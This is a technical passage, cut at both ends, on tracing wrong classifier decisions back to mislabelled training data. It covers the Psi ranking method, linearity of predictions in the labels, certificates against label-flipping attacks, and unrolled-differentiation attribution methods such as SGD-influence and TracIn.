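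Brophy and colleagues conclude that fixed splits give better estimates for groups of examples because they filter out this noise. That is a good reason to keep the tree structure fixed when Psi ranks suspect labels, since Psi has to find sets of wrong labels. It is a weaker reason to trust Psi's inequality, because the experiment tested only how well each method ranked the labels, not how accurately it predicted the size of the effects.

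## Ranking labels as causes of a wrong decision: the Psi experiments

Psi uses the linear formulas to rank training labels by how likely each is to have caused a given error. Chakarov and colleagues tested the ranking on four datasets.

### Why flipping one label at a time finds nothing

Their paper uses an election in which 56 people voted for A and 45 for B to explain the problem. If any one of A's supporters had voted for B, A would still have won 55 to 46. No single vote decided the election, although the 56 votes together clearly did. Changing the winner would have taken six switches. Testing Alice's five car labels one at a time fails for the same reason.

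This test is whether the outcome would have been different without the cause. In *Probabilities of causation* (1999), the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls the chance that it would have been different the probability of necessity, and notes that lawsuits mostly depend on it. He contrasts it with the probability of sufficiency (PS), the chance that introducing the cause would produce the outcome in situations where both are absent. A health official might want to know the PS of a toxin, the chance that exposure would make a healthy, unexposed person ill.

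PS can separate causes that are equally necessary. *Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) gives the example of a fire that needs both a struck match and oxygen. Striking a match where there is no fire will usually start one, because oxygen is almost always present. Supplying oxygen to a room that has none will rarely start a fire, because people rarely strike matches. The match therefore has a high PS and the oxygen a low one.

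For Psi, the cause is a training label with its given value, and the outcome is the error:

PS(i) = P(error returns when label i is restored | label i is changed and the error is absent)

A small weighted vote shows how to compute this. One state has two electoral votes and two states have one each. All three chose A, who needs at least three of the four votes to win. Suppose each state had been equally likely to choose either candidate. If the large state chose B, A would lose in all four combinations of the small states' choices. Switching the large state back to A makes A win in three of them, all but the one where both small states chose B.

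| State | Cases where it chose B and A lost | Cases where switching it to A makes A win | PS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Each small one | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |

In the election with 101 equal votes, the same assumption gives each of A's supporters a PS of about 0.15. B's supporters have a PS of zero, because switching a vote to B never makes A win. If each vote instead keeps its actual value with 90% probability, the PS of A's supporters rises to about 0.45. The score thus depends heavily on which alternatives are assumed to be likely.

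### Sampling other labelings

Psi estimates PS by sampling:

1. It draws a labelling close to the given one. Chakarov and colleagues assume that few labels are wrong, so their sampling distribution makes large numbers of changes unlikely.
2. It predicts the decision on the test input with the linear formula and discards the labelling if the error is still there.
3. It takes each changed label in turn, restores its given value while leaving the other changes in place, and predicts the decision again.
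4. It records whether the error returned.

Suppose a sampled labelling corrects three of Alice's five cars and also changes the label of a dog. The classifier now classifies the test car as a vehicle. Restoring the wrong label on any one of the three cars brings the error back, so each car gets a point. Restoring the dog's original label probably makes no difference, so the dog gets none. Over many samples, the cars accumulate more points than the dog.

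Computing Psi by actual retraining would take far too long. Drawing 1,000 labelings separately for each of 2,000 labels, and training twice per labeling, would require up to four million training runs. Chakarov and colleagues reduce this number by using the same samples for every label, but a labeling with 50 changes would still need 50 further runs, one for each restored label. The linear formula avoids these runs because restoring a label changes only one term of a sum.

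*Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items* (Zhang, Zhu and Wright, 2018) describes DUTI, a tool that searches for a small set of label changes that makes the classifier agree with a few verified examples. DUTI must retrain the classifier at each step of the search. This retraining takes up most of its running time and limits it to a few thousand training examples.

Later methods also reuse samples. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) values a training example by how much it improves a model's accuracy, on average, when it joins a random subset of the others. The same collection of subsets serves all n examples, which cuts the number of training runs needed by a factor of n. The paper's results also support averaging over many altered datasets. Wang and Jia flipped 10% of the labels in 13 datasets and flagged the 10% of examples with the lowest values. They scored each method on F1, which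 combines the share of flagged labels that are wrong with the share of wrong labels found. Data Banzhaf scored between 0.16 and 0.49, compared with 0.07 to 0.17 for leave-one-out retraining and an expected score of about 0.10 for random flagging.

Leave-one-out did poorly partly because training a neural network involves chance. When Wang and Jia repeated the calculation with different random seeds, the leave-one-out rankings had a correlation of about 0.001 with each other, compared with 0.86 for Data Banzhaf. Psi avoids this noise within a ranking because all its predictions start from the same recorded run, but a different run could still produce a different ranking.

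Chakarov and colleagues describe the program they print for the shared samples as equivalent to the original, but it returns zero whenever a sample leaves the label unchanged. It therefore computes PS multiplied by the fraction of the samples kept by Psi in which the label differs from its given value. In the small vote, the large state would get 0.60 instead of 0.75, and each small state 0.20 instead of 0.33.

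### The ranking follows the coefficients

In the small vote, the state with more weight has the higher PS. In any weighted vote, a heavier voter never has a lower PS than a lighter one if the sampling distribution depends only on how many votes change. This is because replacing the lighter voter's switch with the heavier voter's moves the total further. The same is true of the printed program's scores, so the discrepancy does not affect the order.

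Psi treats each label as a voter whose weight is its coefficient in the linear formula. For a single test error, PS should therefore rank labels by their coefficients, apart from ties and sampling noise. With the corrected formula for logistic regression and a single step size, the coefficient is proportional to the dot product of the training and test features. If a film review is wrongly classified as negative, Psi would rank the training reviews labelled negative by how many words they share with that review, weighted by how often the words occur. The formula printed in the main text would also rank well-fitted reviews higher.

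This rule closely resembles a baseline that Zhang and colleagues tested against DUTI. The baseline finds the verified example nearest to each training example, flags the training example if their labels differ, and ranks the flagged examples from closest to farthest. It did about as well as influence functions overall, though DUTI beat both. Such a rule needs the labels. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, with 20% label noise to test similarity measures that ignore labels. These measures were hardly better than random selection at finding wrong labels.

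A wrong step size does not change this order, but Psi can rank the labels only if some of the sampled labelings remove the error. In the 100-step car example, the last-step formula predicted "animal" even with all five labels corrected, so Psi would have discarded every sample that changed only the car labels.

### Four datasets with known errors

Chakarov and colleagues used two real and two synthetic datasets, and deliberately changed some labels so that they would know which labels were wrong.

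| Dataset | Task | Features | Training examples | Label noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentiment | positive or negative film review | 13,132 | 2,000 | systematic, 10% |
| income | high or low income, from census data | 122 | 4,000 | systematic, 10% |
| 2gauss | two well-separated groups of points | 2 | 1,000 | random, 10% |
| concentric | two groups of points, hard to separate | 2 | 2,000 | random, 10% |

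The systematic noise imitates a fault in data collection, like the one in Alice's script. For the film reviews, this meant choosing a word that appears in 10% of them and labelling all of those reviews negative. For the census data, it meant choosing a demographic group that makes up 10% of the population and labelling everyone in it as having a high income. Some of these reviews and people probably already had the assigned label, so fewer than 10% of the labels may have been wrong.

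The noise caused new errors on the test set, and Chakarov and colleagues gave these errors to Psi. They then flipped the labels that Psi ranked highest, without inspecting them, and retrained. The table lists their results, with error rates measured on a separate validation set. They give only one running time per dataset.

| Dataset | Model | "Accuracy" of Psi | Error, clean labels | Error, noisy labels | Error after Psi's flips | Minutes |
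|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentiment | logistic regression | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 24 |
| | boosted trees | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.21 | |
| income | logistic regression | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 58 |
| | boosted trees | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.19 | |
| 2gauss | logistic regression | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 12 |
| | boosted trees | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | |
| concentric | logistic regression | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 14 |
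| | boosted trees | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 | |

The paper's text defines "accuracy" as the share of flagged labels that were wrong, but the table's caption defines it as the share of the introduced errors that Psi found. The text's definition seems more likely to be right, because the text compares the results with the 10% that random picking would achieve. Under this definition, a score of 1.00 means that Psi flagged no correct labels, but it may have missed many wrong ones. That would explain why the trees' error on the film reviews fell only to 0.21, instead of returning to 0.18. The result for trees on 2gauss also differs between the text (34%) and the table (0.38).

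### Systematic and random noise

Psi did well on the systematic noise. With trees, its flips undid five-sixths of the damage on the income data and about five-eighths on the film reviews. With logistic regression, they undid a third on the income data and half on the film reviews.

If 58% of the flagged labels were wrong, flipping 100 of them corrected 58 errors and introduced 42, yet logistic regression's validation error on the reviews still fell from 0.24 to 0.19. Scattered errors probably do less harm than errors that all involve the same word. The synthetic datasets are consistent with this, since randomly flipping 10% of their labels raised the validation error by at most 0.02. In normal use, a person would check Psi's suggestions before changing any labels and could catch many of the 42 mistaken ones. But people also make mistakes, and *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025)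 warns that relabelling can add errors.

Zhang and colleagues consider systematic errors much harder to find than isolated ones because the wrong labels are consistent with each other. Psi has an advantage here because it starts from test inputs whose correct labels are known. A positive review containing the chosen word that now gets a negative decision points fairly directly to the training reviews with that word. Trees can also isolate the word or the demographic group with a single split, which may be why every label Psi flagged using trees was indeed wrong.

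Chakarov and colleagues explain the trees' better results by saying that fewer labels affect each decision. This does not fit the results on 2gauss, where logistic regression did far better than the trees, at 0.93 against 0.38. The noise there raised the error by only 0.01 or 0.02, so Psi had few new test errors to work from.

On the concentric data, Psi was barely better than random picking with logistic regression. Chakarov and colleagues say it could not distinguish the added noise from noise already in the data. But the trees' error on the clean labels was only 0.09, compared with 0.47 for logistic regression, so most of logistic regression's errors probably came from using a straight line to separate the groups. Zhang and colleagues describe this as one of three situations in which a classifier makes mistakes although every training label is right. The other two are overfitting and test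 inputs unlike anything in the training data. In their examples of all three, DUTI still flagged labels, all of them correct. Psi also ranks labels whether or not any of them caused the mistake, so a high rank is only a reason to check a label.

### Several test errors and the choice of a threshold

Using several test errors together improved the ranking. When Chakarov and colleagues added 18 test errors on the film reviews with logistic regression, the share of flagged labels that were wrong rose from 0.45 to 0.54. Psi counts the combined error as present only if the classifier gets every test input wrong, so a sampled labelling passes the second step if at least one is right. The ranking no longer has to follow the coefficients for any single test input, and the sampling can add information that the coefficients do not provide.

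They also tested how many of the ranked labels to flip. They flipped labels in descending order of PS and measured the validation error of logistic regression as they went. The error fell until they reached a PS of 0.28, then rose. They suggest drawing this curve for each new dataset to choose a threshold. This is sensible because PS depends on the sampling distribution and the test errors, so there is no reason to expect 0.28 to work elsewhere. The curve requires a validation set with reliable labels, and its lowest point will slightly underestimate the error on new data, because the same validation set was used to choose the threshold.

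### How much the results support the linear formula

Psi's task was easier in these experiments than it would be in practice. Chakarov and colleagues gave it only the test errors that the noise had introduced, which they could identify because they had the clean labels. A user like Alice would not know which errors the noise had caused. If the test set resembles the validation set, up to 14 of every 24 errors that logistic regression made on the film reviews would have occurred without the noise.

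The experiments also lack a comparison with a simple method, and simple methods are often good at finding wrong labels. Sharchilev and colleagues added label noise to a dataset and compared their influence estimates for boosted trees with a detector that flags an example if the model predicts the opposite label. The detector performed best, and the influence estimates did almost as well. Because the detector doesn't predict the effects of retraining, success at finding wrong labels is weak evidence that a method can predict them.

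Researchers nevertheless use this task to check such predictions. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) does so where leave-one-out retraining would take too much computation. Brophy and colleagues instead tested how well wrong labels were detected separately from the effects of retraining.

Chakarov and colleagues flipped the flagged labels and retrained, which lowered the validation errors. But they do not report how often the linear formula and retraining give the same decision for the same labeling. Psi uses the formula to predict the decision for every labeling it samples, so they could have checked it by retraining on a few hundred of those labelings and counting the agreements.

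## Models whose predictions are exactly linear in the labels

Psi's formula is only an approximation because logistic regression converts scores into probabilities with a nonlinear function. Least squares instead minimises the squared difference between each example's score and its label, so the residual is the label minus the score. The final score is therefore exactly linear in the labels after any number of training steps.

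Least squares is better known for predicting quantities such as prices, but it can also classify examples if they are labeled −1 or +1 and the sign of the score decides the class. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) point out in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* that for two classes this is equivalent to Fisher's linear discriminant and works well in practice.

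### Every iterate is affine in the labels

Let yᵢ be the label of example i, which can now be any number. One gradient step with step size α is

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + α Σᵢ (yᵢ − θₖ·xᵢ) xᵢ

Collecting the terms that contain θₖ gives

θₖ₊₁ = (I − αH) θₖ + α Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, where H = Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix and H is the Hessian. H contains only features, without the probabilities that appear in the Hessian of logistic regression, so it is the same at every step and under every labelling.

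The proof is by induction. Suppose that after k steps the parameters have the form

θₖ = bₖ + Σᵢ yᵢ mₖ,ᵢ

where the vectors bₖ and mₖ,ᵢ do not depend on the labels. A function like this, a constant plus a linear part, is called affine. The starting point θ₀ has this form, with every m₀,ᵢ equal to zero, because training chooses it without looking at the labels. Inserting the form into the update gives the same form again, with

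bₖ₊₁ = (I − αH) bₖ and mₖ₊₁,ᵢ = (I − αH) mₖ,ᵢ + α xᵢ

Neither line contains a label, so every iterate is affine in the labels. This holds even if the run doesn't converge and the step size varies from step to step, so it covers the early-stopped runs that *Failures and Successes of Cross-Validation for Early-Stopped Gradient Descent* (2024) analyses.

Following the second recursion back to the start gives the effect of a label change. If yᵢ changes by δ, the parameters after T steps change by

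δ α Σₛ (I − αH)ˢ xᵢ, with s running from 0 to T − 1

At each step, the label change shifts the parameters by δαxᵢ. Every later step multiplies that shift by I − αH, because the changed parameters alter the residuals. The shift from the last step (s = 0) is therefore unchanged, while the shift from the first step has been multiplied T − 1 times. The last-step approximation keeps only the term with s = 0. The additive approximation keeps all T terms but replaces each matrix with I, which ignores the effect of the changed parameters on later residuals.

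The dot product of this change with a test input x is the coefficient cᵢ of label i, as in Psi's inequality. Because H is symmetric, a program can apply the sum to x once and then take the dot product of the result with each xᵢ. Computing all the coefficients for one test input takes about as much work as one training run.

For Alice's five cars, with labels of +1 for "animal" and −1 for "vehicle", two steps of size 0.1 from zero give the test car a score of 0.75. Correcting one, two or three labels lowers the score to 0.45, 0.15 or −0.15. Each correction lowers it by exactly 0.30, whereas in logistic regression the corrections had unequal effects.

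### Two training examples and four answers

The shortcuts can get the coefficients wrong even when predictions are exactly linear in the labels. In this example, the two training examples are A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 0.1), so H is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.01. Training takes 50 steps of size 0.1, and the test input is (1, 5). The table shows how much the test score changes per unit change in a label.

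| Method | Effect of A's label | Effect of B's label |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining for 50 steps | 0.995 | 2.44 |
| Last step only | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| All 50 steps without feedback | 5 | 2.5 |
| Solution at convergence | 1 | 50 |

B's label matters more than twice as much as A's, but both the last-step and additive approximations rank A first. The additive approximation is nearly right for B but five times too large for A. The converged solution, which uses the inverse of H, is twenty times too large for B and nearly right for A.

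The two examples differ in how far training has progressed. Along a direction in which H has the value κ, the response after T steps has covered a fraction 1 − (1 − ακ)ᵀ of the way to its converged value. For A, κ is 1 and the fraction is 99.5%, so feedback has already cancelled most of the accumulated pushes. For B, κ is 0.01 and the fraction is only 4.9%. B's response would take 693 steps to get halfway and about 4,600 to reach 99%. A single correction factor can't fix the shortcuts, because each direction needs its own.

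Which of the two labels has the larger effect also depends on when training stops. A's effect is larger for the first 16 steps, and B's overtakes it at step 17.

The errors affect decisions as well as rankings. If the test score is 2 above the threshold, lowering B's label by one unit reverses the decision, but lowering A's by the same amount does not. The last-step approximation predicts that neither change would reverse it, and the additive approximation predicts that both would.

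As the step size approaches zero, the fraction becomes 1 − e^(−κτ), where τ is the step size times the number of steps. *Early Stopping for Regression Trees* (2025) gives the corresponding matrix for least squares. In *SWIFT*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) apply the same response to image generators. They prove, for an idealised model, that training for a limited time towards a deliberately exaggerated target can end closer to the true target. The proof works because the result is linear in the target even before training converges.

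### What must stay fixed

The induction requires everything in the update except the labels to be the same in both runs. It still works with small batches, if their order is fixed, and with a penalty on the squared length of the parameters. But some common training choices depend on the labels in ways that are easy to miss. A line search uses the loss to pick step sizes, so the library behind Psi would not have been exactly linear even with squared error. Relabelling can also change the stopping time if training stops when the validation error starts to rise. *Early Stopping for Regression Trees* also lists conjugate gradients, a faster way of solving least squares, as a nonlinear method because it chooses its directions from the data.

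The features must not depend on the labels either, so Rosenfeld and colleagues took them from networks trained on other data or without labels. To distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, for example, they trained a network on the other eight digits and used its internal values as features.

### Wide neural networks

A neural network normally learns its features from the labels. The smallest example has two parameters, a and b, and gives an input x the score abx. Suppose a and b both start at 1, and the model trains for one step of size 0.1 on a single example with x = 1. If the label is 1, the score stays at 1. A label of 2 raises the score by 0.21, to 1.21, but a label of 0 lowers it by only 0.19, to 0.81. The score is therefore not linear in the label even after one step. This happens because b acts as the feature that a multiplies, and the step moves b towards the label as well as a.

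If the network has m such pairs and the summed score is divided by the square root of m, the linear part of the step stays about the same size as m grows, but the part with the squared residual shrinks in proportion to 1/m for a given starting score. In a very wide network, each parameter moves so little that the features hardly change.

The general version starts from a first-order expansion of the network's score f around its initial parameters θ₀:

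f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

If this approximation stays accurate throughout training, the network is a linear model whose features for x are the entries of the gradient ∇f(x; θ₀). The neural tangent kernel Q(x, x′) is the dot product of these gradients for two inputs, averaged over random starting parameters. With squared error, the final score is affine in the labels, and the kernel, the step size and the number of steps determine the coefficients. The formula is the same as before, except that Q replaces the dot products of the features.

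A network of finite width matches the kernel model only approximately. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) cites a bound for a closely related type of training. With high probability, the gap between the two models' outputs is at most a constant times ln(w)/√w, where w is the width of the network's narrowest layer. Increasing w from a thousand to a million reduces this bound by a factor of only about 16.

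The gap also depends on the size of the label change. Arpit (2026), in *TPV*, derives how much random label noise changes the predictions of a linearised network. The noise has the most effect along directions in which the training data vary little and the test inputs vary a lot, like B's direction in the example. Arpit adds that very large noise can push the parameters out of the region where the linearisation holds. Beyond that region, the relabelled run's kernel differs from the recorded one, and the coefficients depend on the labels.

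### Certificates against label flips

Exact coefficients make it possible to prove that no set of up to r label flips would change a given decision. Such a proof is called a certificate. Because the score is linear in the labels, the effects of flips add up, so it is enough to check the r flips that push the score most toward a different decision. If those flips don't change the decision, no other set of up to r flips will.

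*Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) applies this method to least squares at its converged solution. In one example, a company's model predicts a salary of $85,720 for a new employee. Increasing one training salary by $10,000 can raise the prediction to at most $90,956. The method can also restrict which labels change and by how much. To model a pay gap, for example, it can allow only increases of up to $2,000 in women's salaries. The certificate is exact, meaning that when certification fails, the method produces label changes that alter the prediction by more than the user allows.

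Rosenfeld and colleagues had used the linearity earlier, for a different classifier. They flip each training label at random with probability q, train on the result, and let the majority over all such noisy labelings decide. This makes the classifier harder to attack, because a few deliberate flips hardly change the distribution of noisy labels. If the winning class has a share p of the votes, r flips cannot change the decision as long as

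r (1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q) ≤ −½ ln(4p(1 − p))

The left side measures how far apart r flips can move the two noise distributions. With q = 0.1, certifying 100 flips requires the losing class to get less than one vote in 10¹⁵³, which no amount of sampling could establish. But in least squares, each vote depends on a weighted sum of independent random labels. Rosenfeld and colleagues need no sampling because the Chernoff bound, a standard inequality, limits how often such a sum crosses the threshold.

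They tested it on Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish. They could reverse more than 99% of an undefended neural network's test decisions with at most 23 flips each. The defended classifier was correct and certified against 23 flips on 81.3% of the test images. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, it was correct and certified against 175 flips on half of the test images. The defence reduces accuracy somewhat. On the handwritten 1s and 7s, the defended classifier was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 99.1% for an undefended network.

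Strictly, these guarantees hold only if the second training run keeps the original penalty. Rosenfeld and colleagues set the penalty's strength with a formula that includes the error of an unpenalised fit on the training labels. Flipping labels changes that error, which changes the penalty and therefore the coefficients.

### Exact certificates for support vector machines

Sabanayagam and colleagues produced the first exact label-flip certificate for neural networks, LabelCert. It covers very wide networks trained with the soft-margin loss, max(0, 1 − yf), which is zero once an example's score f is on the correct side by at least 1. Training such a network is equivalent to training a support vector machine (SVM) with the network's tangent kernel. The score of an SVM is

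f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢyᵢ Q(xᵢ, x), with 0 ≤ wᵢ ≤ C

The constant C limits the weight of any one example. Examples that the model classifies correctly and outside the margin get a weight of zero, and the others are the support vectors. Changing the labels can change which examples are support vectors, so the weights depend on the labels and the score isn't linear in the labels.

LabelCert therefore has to search over the labels and the weights together. It writes the conditions for optimal weights as constraints and converts each product of a label and a weight into linear inequalities. This conversion is exact because a label has only two values. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a standard optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. It has three such variables for every labelled example, and the time to solve it can grow exponentially with their number.

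For that reason, Sabanayagam and colleagues tested it on problems with few labels. They certified graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations. One dataset had two classes, with ten labelled papers in each. The most robust architecture was correct and certified against one flipped label on 79.1% of the papers. Another architecture reached 52.8%, and a model that ignored the citations reached only 22.7%. No prediction could be certified against four flips.

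In these figures, the attacker can choose different flips for each test paper. If the attacker must use the same four flips against all 50 test papers, more than 40% of the predictions remain unchanged for the architectures compared. Surprisingly, a fifth flip changed few additional predictions for some architectures, and the cause of this plateau is unknown.

### When the weights do not depend on the labels

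*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition that makes searching over the weights unnecessary. If, for every training example, the absolute kernel values between it and all training examples, including itself, sum to at most 1/C, then every weight equals C, whatever the labels are.

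The proof is short. An SVM chooses its weights to minimise

−Σᵢ wᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼyᵢyⱼ Q(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The derivative with respect to wᵢ is

−1 + Σⱼ wⱼyᵢyⱼ Q(xᵢ, xⱼ)

No weight exceeds C and the labels only affect signs, so the sum is at most C times the sum of the absolute kernel values, which the condition limits to 1. The derivative is therefore never positive, so raising a weight never makes the objective worse, and all the weights go to their upper limit C.

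This classifier outputs the sign of Σᵢ yᵢQ(xᵢ, x), a vote in which each training example's label is weighted by the example's similarity to the test input. The robustness assumption provably holds for it because these weights do not depend on the labels.

But this works because the condition restricts the classifier to one whose training examples do not affect each other. With ordinary dot products as the kernel, the vote gives the same decision as logistic regression after a single step from zero. For examples A and B, the condition requires C to be at most 1, and their labels then count in the ratio 1 to 0.5. The last-step approximation wrongly predicted this same ratio for least squares. With C = 100, the ratio becomes 1 to 50, as in least squares at convergence.

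The condition is also strict, since with 50,000 examples and kernel values of about 1, C could be at most 0.00002. There is no need to compute the limit exactly, because every C below it gives the same decisions. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that accuracy on CIFAR-10 remains competitive in this range.

Sorting the training examples by their contribution to the score is enough to find the fewest label flips that change a decision. Suppose five examples contribute 4, 3, 2, 1 and −1 in favour of the current decision, for a total of 9. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its contribution. Flipping the largest lowers the total to 1, so the decision is certified against any single flip, but flipping the two largest lowers it to −5 and changes the decision.

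This method, ScaLabelCert, can certify some CIFAR-10 test images against up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the training labels. The usual alternative splits the training data into disjoint parts, trains a classifier on each and takes a majority vote. A flip can then change only one vote, but with 1,000 parts no certificate can cover more than 500 flips.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues also combine the two approaches by calculating how many flips each voter can withstand. They used kernel regression, which is least squares with a kernel and is linear in the labels for any penalty strength. Kernel regression needs the kernel values between all pairs of training examples, which is 2.5 billion numbers for the whole of CIFAR-10, so splitting the data also makes the calculation feasible. Half of the correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images were certified against 219 flips with 10 parts and 173 flips with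 1,000 parts. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the figure was 356 flips with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200 parts.

The CIFAR-10 comparison holds for voters of the same kind and with a strong penalty. With a weak penalty, more parts helped. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier ensemble with 1,000 parts that was correct and certified against 392 flips on half of all CIFAR-10 test images, better than either figure. But splitting works badly when labels are scarce. On a citation dataset with seven classes, Gosch and colleagues found that using 80 parts reduced accuracy from about 79% to about 40%.

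The CIFAR-10 results are also less informative about neural networks than the paper's title suggests. The certified network has one hidden layer, no nonlinear activation and infinite width, and its inputs are features that another network learned without labels. The tangent kernel of such a network is essentially the dot product of its inputs, so the certificates apply to a linear classifier on fixed features. One alternative for ordinary networks of finite width is to bound every parameter through every training step, but Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that these bounds can become useless within a few iterations, especially with more than two classes.

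## Carrying a label change through every training step

The step-by-step argument that gives exact coefficients for least squares gives only approximate ones for logistic regression and ordinary neural networks, because the curvature of their loss changes as the parameters move. The approximation is to use the recorded run's curvature for the relabelled run as well when calculating how the gap between the two runs changes at each step.

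### The recurrence

Suppose a second run has new labels but the same starting parameters, batches and step sizes. Let θ′ₖ be its parameters at step k, and let dₖ = θ′ₖ − θₖ be their gap from the recorded run. The gap starts at zero and changes at each step because the new labels change the residuals of the relabelled examples, and any existing gap changes the residuals of all the examples.

The direct effect of the labels is the same as in a single step of logistic regression, except that ∇f, the gradient of the score with respect to the parameters, takes the place of the features. At step k it is

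eₖ = αₖ Σᵢ (t′ᵢ − tᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ; θₖ)

where f(x; θ) is the model's score and the sum runs over the relabelled examples in that step's batch.

The changed parameters alter the gradient of the loss by about Hₖdₖ, where Hₖ is the Hessian of the batch's loss at the recorded iterate. Adding the two effects gives the recurrence:

dₖ₊₁ ≈ (I − αₖHₖ) dₖ + eₖ

The matrix I − αₖHₖ describes the feedback. It determines how much of the existing gap survives the next step. Applying the recurrence from d₀ = 0 to the end of a run of T steps gives

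d_T ≈ Σₖ (I − α_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − αₖ₊₁Hₖ₊₁) eₖ, with k running from 0 to T − 1

Each direct effect passes through the feedback matrices of all later steps. Applying the chain rule to the whole training run in this way is called unrolled differentiation. The score of a test input x changes by about ∇f(x; θ_T)·d_T. This change is still linear in the labels, so an inequality like Psi's again determines the decision, but its coefficients depend on the whole run.

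For least squares, the recurrence is exact. In logistic regression, the only error comes from Hₖ, because the relabelled run passes through parameters where the curvature differs. In a neural network, ∇f also depends on the parameters, so the direct effects are approximate too.

### What the shortcuts leave out

As with least squares, the last-step approximation keeps only the final direct effect, and the additive approximation replaces every feedback matrix with I.

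In the two-step run with five mislabelled cars, every car has p = 0.924 at the start of the second step, so the Hessian is 5 × 0.924 × 0.076 = 0.35 and the feedback matrix is the single number 0.65. Relabelling one car lowers the score by 1 in the first step. The second step keeps 0.65 of that drop and lowers the score by another 1, so the predicted total drop is 1.65.

| Cars relabelled | Last step only | Additive | Full recurrence | Retrained |
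|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.88 | 2.88 | 2.88 | 2.88 |
| 1 | 1.88 | 0.88 | 1.23 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 0.88 | −1.12 | −0.42 | 0.39 |
| 3 | −0.12 | −3.12 | −2.07 | −0.39 |

The full recurrence comes closest for one flip. For two or three flips it overshoots, because the cars' probabilities move away from 1 to values where the curvature is higher than in the recorded run. The last-step approximation does better for two or three flips, but only because its two omissions partly cancel in such a short run. In the 100-step version, the last-step approximation was far off.

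Experiments with real data also suggest that a few steps are not enough. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* compares several ways of ranking training examples for a logistic regression on photographs of clothing. It starts from the optimum, gives examples extra weight, and follows the effect for one step, for five steps, or until the model reaches its new optimum. One step and five steps gave similar rankings, but the one-step ranking was almost uncorrelated with the ranking at the new optimum.

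### Methods from before 2025

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019) derived the full product for removed examples in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*. They call their method SGD-influence, after stochastic gradient descent. The direct effect of removing an example is the negative of its contribution to the update.

During training, the program saves each step's parameters, step size and list of examples. It then goes through the steps in reverse, starting with a vector u, such as the gradient of the test score at the final parameters. At each step, it takes the dot product of u with the gradient of each example in the batch, adds the result to that example's total, and replaces u with u − αHu. One backward pass therefore produces a total for every training example.

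The program doesn't have to store the Hessian, which would have a trillion entries for a model with a million parameters, because it computes Hu directly as the gradient of a dot product. But it does need the parameters from every step, which take up about half a gigabyte per step for a language model with 120 million parameters. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the largest model anyone had used exact unrolling on by then had 300,000 parameters. For large models, Hara and colleagues also considered retracing only the last pass through the data, which leaves out all earlier training steps.

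Hara and colleagues checked their estimates for logistic regression and small neural networks by retraining without each of 200 examples in turn, and found them accurate. Their theoretical guarantees are weaker. For a strongly convex loss, they prove an error bound that shrinks as training continues, but the effect of the removed example shrinks too, and the bound is always at least 1.4 times that effect. The bound therefore cannot guarantee that the estimate has the right sign. For non-convex losses, their bound grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps.

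Later work removed some of the practical limits. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* carries each training example's effect forward to the end of the run and stores the result as a vector, so estimating the effect on a new test input takes only dot products. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the recurrence to AdamW, the optimiser that most modern models use, and gets more accurate estimates than the original formula.

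*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces TracIn, which leaves out the feedback. TracIn uses a few checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training. At each checkpoint, it takes the dot product of the loss gradients for the training example and the test example and multiplies it by the step size. It then adds up the results.

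Pruthi and colleagues used this sum to estimate how much each use of an example lowered the test loss during the recorded run, not how retraining on changed data would alter that loss. If training uses one example at a time, the exact amounts add up to the total fall in the test loss. In the two-step car run, applying TracIn's sum to the score over both steps gives each of the five cars an equal share of the final 2.88, or 0.58. Removing one car lowers the score by only 0.40 because of the feedback.

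Pruthi and colleagues prefer their question when the training set contains near-copies, like Alice's cars, because deleting a single copy may change little. But a method that predicts the decision under corrected labels has to account for how the corrections change the remaining examples' effect on training.

The TracIn experiments test predictions at individual steps and the detection of wrong labels. On handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes in test loss at single steps had a correlation of 0.978. This does not show that summing these predictions over all steps predicts the result of retraining. Another experiment changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and ranked each example by its influence on its own loss. The first 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for influence functions and another method.

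Bae and colleagues tried to keep the feedback without storing every step. Their method, SOURCE, divides the run into segments and treats the average gradient and the Hessian as constant within each one. Let τ be the step size times the number of steps in a segment. In a direction with curvature κ, the segment then multiplies an example's average gradient by

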